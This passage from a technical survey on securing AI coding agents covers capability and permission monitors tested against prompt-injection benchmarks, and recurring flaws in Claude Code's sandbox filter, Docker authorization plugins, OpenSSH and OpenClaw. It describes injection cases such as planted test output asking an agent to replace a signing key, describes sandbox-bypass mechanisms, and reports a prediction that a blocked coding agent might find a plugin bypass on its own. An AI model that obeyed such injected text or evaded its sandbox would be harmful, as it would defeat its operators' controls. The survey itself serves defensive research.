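| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

The policy has gaps, and the zeros for GPT-5.4 are partly due to the newer model. Some attacks still worked on GPT-4o under the same policies. In some of those, the attacker wanted only a misleading answer, which a check on tools can't stop. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect or a source that nobody had marked as untrusted.

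Suresh and Gao emphasise that AgentCap lowers task success by at most 4.2 percentage points under attack. The drop is sometimes larger without an attack, reaching 7.2 points for GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo. Progent, an earlier design in which a model generates the policies, lowered task success more. With GPT-4o, it completed 59.6% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 74.9% for AgentCap, and stopped a similar share of attacks. Progent often limited arguments to values it had predicted from the task, so it refused legitimate calls with other values.

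Each AgentCap check took less than 0.2 milliseconds, even for a chain of three delegations. In a separate scenario, a baseline with short-lived tokens but none of the other rules let eight calls through before its allowance ran out.

The policies for these tests were written from the benchmark's tool descriptions and lists of user tasks. Suresh and Gao froze them before the runs, and none of the rules targeted particular attacks. But the operator of a coding agent doesn't have a list of its future tasks. A tool that analyses policies before use should help. In a customer-service policy, it found one permission that was impossible to obtain because two rules contradicted each other. Suresh and Gao have not yet tested attackers who adapt to AgentCap, or delegation between agents that different organisations run.

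### Tracked capabilities: checking the agent's code before it runs

DelegateGuard and AgentCap check actions as they happen. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), by Martin Odersky and colleagues, describes TACIT, a system that does much of the checking before the agent's code runs. The agent writes a small Scala 3 program instead of calling tools directly, and the compiler rejects the program if it uses a capability it should not have.

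TACIT uses an experimental feature of Scala that records capabilities in types. A type normally describes what a value is, such as a number or a function, but here it also lists the capabilities the value can use. A function of type `A ->{file} B` turns an A into a B and may use the capability `file`. A function of type `A -> B` can't use any capabilities, so it can't print, write to disk or contact the network.

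To work with files, the agent's program requests a folder and receives a capability that is valid only inside one block of code. Code that keeps the capability after the block ends won't compile. Some checks still happen while the program runs, such as whether a path is inside the folder.

TACIT protects secrets by wrapping them in a type called `Classified`. The program can transform a wrapped value only with a function that has no capabilities, and the result stays wrapped. If the agent prints it, the user sees the real text and the agent sees asterisks. A second, trusted model can summarise a classified document and return a wrapped summary, so the agent can organise work on a secret without learning what it says.

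This avoids the problem in Proposition 1, because the agent can't remove the wrapper the way a session can leave out a label. But a coding agent has to read the source code it repairs. If that code is the secret, it can't stay wrapped, and a comment that quotes it could leak it as before.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a sample project with a folder of secrets. Some trials used hidden instructions, and in others the user asked for the secrets directly. With the wrapper, no secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials with each of two models. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked no secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 leaked none in 91.6%. MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 trials where the user's own request was malicious.

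On AgentDojo, only one attack against TACIT counted as a success, and that was a quirk of the scoring, because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's choice. Odersky and colleagues say TACIT's task completion rate is comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks untrusted data while a restricted program runs. This overstates TACIT's results with o4-mini-high, which completed 53% of office tasks with TACIT and 81% with CaMeL. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed far more travel tasks than CaMeL.

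In other tests, agents did about as well writing Scala as calling tools. On simulated customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with TACIT. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of about five problems. Odersky and colleagues attribute the drop to how much coding relies on shell commands.

The guarantee also does not extend to shell commands, because the compiler checks the agent's program but not the external programs it starts, such as a test runner. TACIT can only restrict which commands the agent may start, so the commands need a sandbox. Users also have to trust the compiler, the second model and a library of about 1,000 lines that defines the capabilities. Parts of such a library can use language features forbidden to the agent if someone has verified those parts by other means.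 The guarantee does not cover leaks through timing.

Delegation should fit this approach well. A parent could give its child a subset of its capabilities, and the compiler would reject any child program that used any others. But Odersky and colleagues leave a full test with several agents to future work. *LACUNA* (2026) extends TACIT's benchmark and gives each agent only the capabilities its task requires.

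### CapScope: separate permissions for each child session

*Authority Is Not a String* presents CapScope, which keeps a separate list of permissions for each session and checks it while the agents run. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) built CapScope on Pi, an open-source coding agent, without changing Pi's code.

Before any session opens a file, a model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns this prediction into a fixed limit on permissions for the whole task, so hostile text in the project can't raise it later. When one session starts another, it requests permissions for the child, and CapScope grants only those within the limit. CapScope then checks each tool call against the permissions of the session that made it.

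Bouras and colleagues give an example similar to the testing session in the earlier release scenario. A runner executes the tests, and a patcher edits the source code. A planted test prints an official-looking request to replace a signing key in the project. The file to be edited is ordinary source code, so a list of forbidden files and commands wouldn't include it. A single policy for the whole task would also permit the edit, because the patcher needs to change source files. CapScope blocks the edit because the runner has no write permission.

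In the experiment, four cooperating sessions repaired small Python projects while hostile instructions appeared in documentation, source comments, test output and other places. Each set-up had 75 runs, all with the model qwen3.5-flash.

| Set-up | Runs where the attack took effect | Successful repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
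| One policy for the whole task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison. Both set-ups tailored permissions to the task before reading the project, and both completed 68 repairs. Using separate permission lists for each session cut successful attacks from 33 to 3. The model still proposed the attacker's action fairly often, in 34 of the CapScope runs.

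Only two of the seven failed repairs came from permissions that were too narrow, because the prediction had left out a file that the patcher needed to edit. In two others, the runner worked out the right edit, but the edit never reached the patcher. The last three had working repairs but ran out of time. Delay is a bigger problem. Sessions kept retrying after a refusal, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit. A person who could reject the first hostile request might end many of these retries, though Bouras and colleagues did not test this.

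All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file that coding agents load automatically and that the parent session would normally read first. Bouras and colleagues explain that hostile text can influence which permissions the parent requests for a child. CapScope limits a child by the task's ceiling, not by the parent's own permissions, so a compromised read-only parent can give a child permission to write if the ceiling allows it. The ceiling therefore sets the limit on what a compromised parent can cause.

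CapScope also can't monitor what an approved command does once it runs. Running the tests runs the project's code, so a planted test that can print a message can also change files unless a sandbox stops it. Commands such as `grep` can also read files outside a session's permitted folders. Bouras and colleagues call CapScope a reference monitor rather than an object-capability system because the model still names files in text and the monitor looks up whether to allow the request.

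### Ending access when a step is finished

A CapScope permission lasts as long as the session that holds it, which can be too long because a session may need a file for one step and then continue for hours. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor that grants access for one step and then removes it.

In the main example, an agent must add a timeout setting to one file and then carry the change into another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it reaches the second file, it requests access under a rule that the task's author wrote beforehand. PORTICO issues a temporary handle, which is close to a capability because it covers a particular file and use. Once the tests pass, the handle stops working and disappears from the agent's options. The agent can't regain access just by asking, because that requires a new trusted event, such as human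 approval.

PORTICO blocked all ten attempts to use a handle after its step had ended, while an otherwise identical system without revocation allowed all ten. This follows almost directly from the design. A more informative result is that revoking access did not affect how well the agent completed tasks in those tests. Showing the agent fewer options also reduced the number of forbidden actions it proposed, from 84 to 67 in one comparison.

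If several sessions act at once, the monitor has to check the handle immediately before each action, or a session could complete an action with access that has just ended.

### Comparing the designs

The table compares the four designs that address delegation between sessions. PORTICO could supplement any of them, because it governs how long access lasts within a task.

| | DelegateGuard | AgentCap | Tracked capabilities (TACIT) | CapScope |
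|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a child | Child's grant must fit within its parent's | Same action and resource, with no more time or uses | Subset of the parent's capabilities; not yet tested | Must fit under the task's ceiling, but can exceed the parent's own list |
| Access to siblings | Can share data, but gains no new destination | Tokens don't work in unrelated sessions | Needs a capability for the sibling; not yet tested | Separate permissions, but shared project files |
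| Revocation | Cancelling a task ends all grants below it | Expiry, use limits and a falling trust score | Access ends with the block of code | Access ends with the session |
| Cost to useful work | No lost tasks in its main tests | 2.0 to 7.2 points without an attack | From 1.7 points worse to 3.7 better | Four fewer repairs in 75, and twice the time |

The costs aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different models and tasks. DelegateGuard's cost was low because its workflows were simple and their grants matched the work exactly. CapScope had to predict what each task would need, as a real coding platform would.

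DelegateGuard has the strongest rules for delegation and revocation, but the researchers tested it only on constructed workflows, apart from a small check that it works inside LangGraph. AgentCap's results come from benchmarks of office work and similar tasks. TACIT ran with a real coding agent, OpenCode, only to measure how many software problems it solved, and its attack tests used a simpler agent. PORTICO ran on copies of real repositories. CapScope is the only one of the four in the table whose designers attacked a working coding agent with child sessions, and they used one inexpensive model and five small projects. Large changes to a codebase would probably cause more wrong predictions and more refusals.

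OpenCode's own approach to child sessions is much looser. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, a child session in OpenCode inherits only its parent's prohibitions. Its permissions come from elsewhere, so it may be able to do something that its parent was neither permitted nor explicitly forbidden to do. OpenCode does stop child sessions from starting their own children unless a developer allows it.

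All the designs that check actions at run time depend on every action passing through the monitor. A research monitor added to OpenClaw, for example, would miss any child session started by a route its developers had overlooked, and OpenClaw's own sandbox check failed in this way. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore want messages, memory and the creation of new sessions to go through DelegateGuard as well, with network controls to stop a session from opening its own connection to the outside.

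## Claude Code's network filter and Docker's authorization plugins: why repaired flaws return

A monitor also has to keep working while developers change the code around it. Security flaws often come back after a repair. This happens in four different ways, and people tend to call them all regressions, but a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Kind of return | What has happened | Example |
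|---|---|---|
| Regression | A later change removed the fix or left it out | OpenSSH, which lost a 2006 fix in 2020 |
| Incomplete fix | The repaired code still fails in some cases | OpenClaw's status tool, which checked session keys properly but not session IDs |
| Same mistake in a parallel code path | The repaired code works, but other code that does the same job lacks the check | OpenClaw's sandbox check, which at first covered only one way to start a child |
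| New flaw in the same component | Someone finds a different mistake near the old one | Claude Code's network filter |

An incomplete fix and a similar mistake in other code look the same from outside, because both leave another way in. Telling them apart requires finding the code that still fails. For example, OpenAI's repairs of 6 July were incomplete because Artifactory itself still accepted messages from agents without a credential.

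### Two flaws in Claude Code's network filter

Claude Code's sandbox sends a session's outbound traffic through a proxy on the user's machine, and the proxy allows connections only to listed hosts. Anthropic explains that the proxy decides based on the hostname a program requests and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Every process a sandboxed command starts has the same restrictions, so a mistake in the filter affects all of them.

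SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two such mistakes. One, CVE-2025-66479, affected users who left the list of allowed hosts empty to block all network access. Anthropic had documented that an empty list would do this, but the filter allowed everything instead. The code used a single test, whether the list contained any hosts, to decide both whether to run the proxy and whether to restrict the network. Anthropic fixed the flaw by separating the two decisions. It was present from the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025 until version 2.0.55 on 26 November.

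The other mistake affected users who had listed some hosts. The filter and the operating system could read the same hostname differently, so the filter could approve one host while the operating system connected to another. A compromised session could have used this to send out source code or credentials. This flaw was also present from 20 October, and Anthropic fixed it in spring 2026.

The hostname flaw is a separate flaw in the same component, not a regression. It was already in the code when Anthropic repaired the empty-list flaw, but that repair did not require changing how the filter reads hostnames. A review of the whole filter in November might have found the hostname flaw four months sooner.

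Aonan Guan, a security researcher who reported the hostname flaw, objects mainly to how little Anthropic told its users. Anthropic assigned the CVE for the empty-list flaw to sandbox-runtime, a library inside Claude Code, and issued no advisory for Claude Code itself. Guan points out that a team using the empty list "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off", either at the time or later. The hostname flaw received no CVE, and the release notes did not mention it.

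Anthropic replied that its team had found and fixed the hostname flaw before Guan reported it. It said the fix appeared in the library's public repository on 27 March and in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March, and that Guan's report arrived on 3 April. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90.

Anthropic's dates show who was first, but they don't resolve the complaint about notifying users. Anyone who reads a fix in a public repository can learn how the old version fails, while users who haven't seen the fix have no particular reason to update.

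The advisory for the empty-list flaw probably wouldn't have alarmed many people anyway. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reproduces the advisory with a severity of 2.3 out of 10 and credits the report to another person, the GitHub user bendrucker. The score assumes that the attacker already has high privileges, which is odd for a sandbox meant to contain untrusted code.

### Fixes that later versions lost

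Docker Engine, the service that runs Docker's containers, by default lets anyone who can reach it give any command. For finer control, an organisation can install an authorization plugin, which checks each request and approves or refuses it. A flaw discovered in 2018 meant that Docker Engine could send the plugin a request without its body, the part that specifies what a new container may do. The plugin might then approve a request it should have refused, and Docker Engine would carry it out in full.

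According to Docker, version 18.09.1 fixed this flaw in January 2019, but version 19.03 and later versions did not include the fix. Someone noticed the omission in April 2024, and Docker released patches that July under the number CVE-2024-41110. This regression happened without anyone having to delete the fix, because it was never carried over from one line of releases to the next.

In October 2020, a developer working on OpenSSH, the usual software for logging in to remote servers, accidentally removed code that a 2006 fix for a timing flaw depended on. *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024), by the security company Qualys, traces CVE-2024-6387 to that change. An attacker could again take over a server as root without logging in, even with the default settings. Qualys found more than 14 million potentially vulnerable servers on the internet.

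Stone (2022), a researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for studying previously unknown flaws, found that a repaired flaw had also returned in Apple's Safari browser. Attackers were using it by the time its return became public.

| Software | First fixed | Fix lost | Return made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Engine | January 2019 | Version 19.03 onward | July 2024 |
| OpenSSH | 2006 | October 2020 | July 2024 |
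| Safari | 2013 | 2016 | 2022 |

Each fix was missing for years. Losing a fix causes no error message and breaks no feature, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the loss.

Docker's authorization plugins failed again in 2026. Docker's *CVE-2026-34040* attributes the new flaw to an incomplete fix for CVE-2024-41110. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the 2024 fix did not properly handle very large requests, so a plugin could again receive a request without its body. Several researchers found the flaw independently, and Docker fixed it in version 29.3.1. The same component has now had a regression and then an incomplete fix, with the same effect each time.

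Docker and the researchers disagree about which plugins the 2026 flaw affects. Docker considers exploitation unlikely and says the flaw affects only plugins that base decisions on a request's body. Vladimir Tokarev of the security company Cyera, one of the researchers who found the flaw, says it works against every plugin. Docker's description is more precise, since a plugin that checks only who sent a request doesn't need the body. But a plugin meant to stop containers from reaching the host's files does need it.

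Cyera also warns that a coding agent might find the bypass by itself after a plugin blocks a request it made for a legitimate debugging task. This is a prediction, not a reported incident, but it doesn't seem far-fetched given how OpenAI's agents behaved in the summer.

Both Docker flaws and Claude Code's hostname flaw arose because one program approved something slightly different from what another program carried out. Hardy's objection to separating a resource's name from the permission to use it applies here too, since the two can fail to match whenever they are separate.

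### How many exploited flaws are variants of old ones

Stone (2022) also counted zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix. By 15 June 2022, researchers had detected and disclosed 18 zero-days that year, and at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Stone concluded that more thorough patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18. SecurityWeek's *Google* (2022) adds that four of the 18 were variants of zero-days that attackers had exploited in 2021.

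The share was somewhat lower over the full year, at more than 40%. The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* reports 41 zero-days, and Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild* reports that 17 were variants. The share in 2020 was 25%.

These numbers do not measure how often repairs fail, which would require counting every repair, including the thousands that held and that nobody wrote about. Project Zero's category of variants also includes attacks that get around an incomplete fix, as well as regressions like Safari's returned flaw. The sample consists of flaws that attackers chose and defenders then noticed, so variants may be overrepresented if attackers study patches to find their next target.

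But that bias makes the figures more useful for deciding where to look. A recently repaired check deserves attention because attackers are likely to look there too.

### What 470 OpenClaw advisories have in common

OpenClaw's public record is large enough to show which mistakes its developers repeated. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies the 470 advisories filed against the platform between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the component that had the flaw and by the attacker's technique. It also compares the code before and after the fix in representative cases.

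| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat app adapters | 119 | 25.3% |
| Approval of shell commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Everything else | 17 | 3.6% |

The last row lists only one advisory for communication between agents, although OpenClaw published four about parent, child and sibling sessions in March alone. The researchers must have counted most of those under the component that contained the mistake, so the low count doesn't mean that sessions rarely interfere with each other.

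Their main finding is that OpenClaw enforced trust separately at each call site, or place in the code that performs a sensitive action. The clearest example is its adapters for 15 messaging platforms, each of which had its own code to decide whether a sender was on the operator's list of trusted people. In 13 advisories, the adapter compared the list with a name that users can change, such as a display name on Nextcloud Talk or a username on Telegram, so someone who took a trusted person's name could pass the check. The platforms also assign permanent IDs, and their documentation explains the difference between these IDs and changeable names.

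The same mistake occurred 13 times in parallel code paths. That count comes from a review of the 35 adapter advisories that existed in February. By April there were 119, so there may have been more cases.

OpenClaw's developers did test this code. One test for the Telegram adapter confirmed that a message got through if the sender's username was on the list, which the developers regarded as a feature. When they fixed the flaw, they renamed the test and changed it to confirm that OpenClaw blocks the message. Before the fix, a careful developer who removed username matching would have seen the test fail and might well have put the matching back.

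For Nextcloud Talk, the developers removed the display name from the inputs of the function that checks senders, and removed name matches from its possible results. Any code that still relies on a name match now causes a compile error. This protects the fix better than a comment would, because developers can't overlook the error.

The flaws in OpenClaw's approval of shell commands followed a different pattern. OpenClaw used a command's text to predict which program would run, but the shell could interpret the same text differently. Over three days in February, the maintainers fixed three bypasses of this kind as separate bugs. Judged by the code involved, they were new flaws in one component, but Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that text is enough to identify a command. They suggest running approved programs directly, without a shell to reinterpret the text.

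They also conclude that a single shared identity check would have prevented all 13 name bypasses. This is plausible but untested. The developers of the Nextcloud adapter deliberately accepted names for convenience, and they might have built the same choice into a shared check. The mistake would then have affected every platform, though a single repair would have fixed it.

### What code scanners catch

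If developers repeat a mistake often enough, a program can search for it. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested how well this works in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), using OpenClawBench, a benchmark they built from 446 OpenClaw advisories. They studied the 229 earlier advisories to write new scanning rules, then tested the rules on the 217 later ones, which they collected only after the rules were finished. The table gives the share of later flaws that each scanner caught.

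| Scanner | Existing rules | Rules written for agent platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The scanners' existing rules missed more than three-quarters of the flaws. Those rules don't cover many patterns specific to agents, and code that fails to check who may control a session looks ordinary to a scanner that has no rule for it.

The new rules worked almost as well on later flaws as on the ones Zhang and colleagues had studied, with a gap of at most four percentage points, which suggests that later flaws repeated earlier patterns. But a rule that flags nearly everything will also catch most flaws, and people had to sort through many false alarms when the researchers ran the rules on current code. Scanning each proposed change could help catch a lost check if someone still reads the alerts.

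### Which remedies address which kind of return

The usual advice is to write a test for every fix. Ullrich (2024), in *SSH "regreSSHion" Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH*, attributes the return of repaired flaws to missing tests and comments, since a developer may remove a check that seems unnecessary. A coding agent told to simplify old code could easily do the same. A comment explaining the check would help the agent as much as a person.

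Tests offer limited protection, even against true regressions. The OpenSSH flaw depended on timing, and Ullrich says an attack needed about 10,000 attempts on 32-bit machines, so an ordinary test would almost always have passed with the flaw present. Docker would have needed a test that ran on version 19.03. If developers had kept both the test and the fix in the older release line, the newer one would have had neither. An incomplete fix will usually pass its own test, because developers tend to write the test for the reported case.

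A shared enforcement point is the better remedy for mistakes in parallel code paths. OpenClaw's sandbox check was such a point, but it did not cover the other limits that child sessions were escaping.

Docker's plugin interface and Claude Code's proxy were already shared enforcement points, and both failed. When all the checks are in one place, a single mistake can expose everything, though a single repair can also close every gap. A shared enforcement point is still a good choice for a platform with many ways to start a session, because developers have less code to get right. But it has to receive exactly what the platform will carry out and refuse anything it can't read in full.

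Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that OpenClaw's parts should exchange structured requests that record where each request came from. OpenClaw already does something similar for messages between sessions. A message from another session used to appear in the recipient's history as if the user had typed it, so a compromised session could send another session instructions that seemed to come from the user. OpenClaw now labels each message as coming from a user, another session or the platform, and adds a short note for the model to messages from other sessions. The label prevents confusion only in code that checks it, and a model may still follow instructions from another session despite the note.

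Carrying fixes across branches would have prevented Docker's regression. Fixes also need to be carried across when one organisation repairs code that others distribute. Beer (2022) reported in November that the maker of a graphics chip component had fixed several flaws, but that Android phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and others had not received the fixes. This left their users in much the same position as if the fixes had regressed. The delay was far shorter for Claude Code, which got the hostname fix four days after the library did.

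Operators can't always check which fixes they have. Qualys warned that the OpenSSH fix was part of a major update and hard to apply to older versions. Ullrich notes that many Linux distributions apply such fixes to older versions without changing the version number, so a server may look vulnerable when it isn't. A vendor that maintains several release lines needs its own record of which fixes each line contains.

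Public advisories let users work out whether they were exposed and replace credentials that may have leaked, though they don't prevent a repaired flaw from returning. Guan says Claude Code's users had no chance to take those steps. Advisories also give developers of similar products a reason to look for the same mistake in their own code. Attackers read them too, but keeping quiet offers little protection when the repaired code is public. Researchers could not have built OpenClawBench or studied 470 flaws in OpenClaw if its developers had fixed them silently. OpenClaw's long list of advisories is poor evidence that it is less secure than a product whose maker announces fewer of its repairs.

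### Whether capability designs would reduce recurrence

None of these studies compares how often flaws return in capability systems and in other software, so the case for capabilities has to rest on how particular flaws arose. That case is stronger for some flaws than for others.

The case for object capabilities is strongest for parallel code paths, such as OpenClaw's routes for starting a child, because developers would not need a separate check on each one. The empty-list flaw would also be less likely, because a session with an empty list of references has no network connection, whereas Anthropic's filter had to switch a restriction on and the mistake left it off.

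Docker's plugin flaws are a harder case because an attenuating wrapper around Docker Engine would have to inspect each request and could miss part of one, as the plugins did. CapSeal's typed operations offer a better model, because a broker that accepts only values it has checked and writes the request itself can't pass on anything it hasn't read.

Capabilities would not protect against losing a fix in the code that implements them. If a developer accidentally removed the line that makes a wrapper refuse write requests, every holder of that wrapper could write. The type checks in TACIT might catch some such mistakes, but TACIT and the other research designs from 2026 are too new to have a record of whether repairs last.

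The closest thing to direct evidence comes from OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers also maintain OpenSSH. In 2001 they added a safer way for the system to perform the operation involved in the timing flaw. When OpenSSH lost its fix 19 years later, servers on common Linux systems were vulnerable, but those on OpenBSD were not. This is only one case, and the mechanism isn't a capability system, but it supports the general argument for removing a hazard from the platform so that safety doesn't depend on every later developer remembering a check.

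Reducing a program's authority can also limit the damage when a flaw returns. Docker Engine has a rootless mode, in which even a container's administrator account corresponds to an ordinary account on the host. Tokarev recommends this mode as a workaround for the 2026 plugin flaw. An attacker who got past the plugin would then have one ordinary user's access, which may include that user's keys and source code, but would not control the whole machine.
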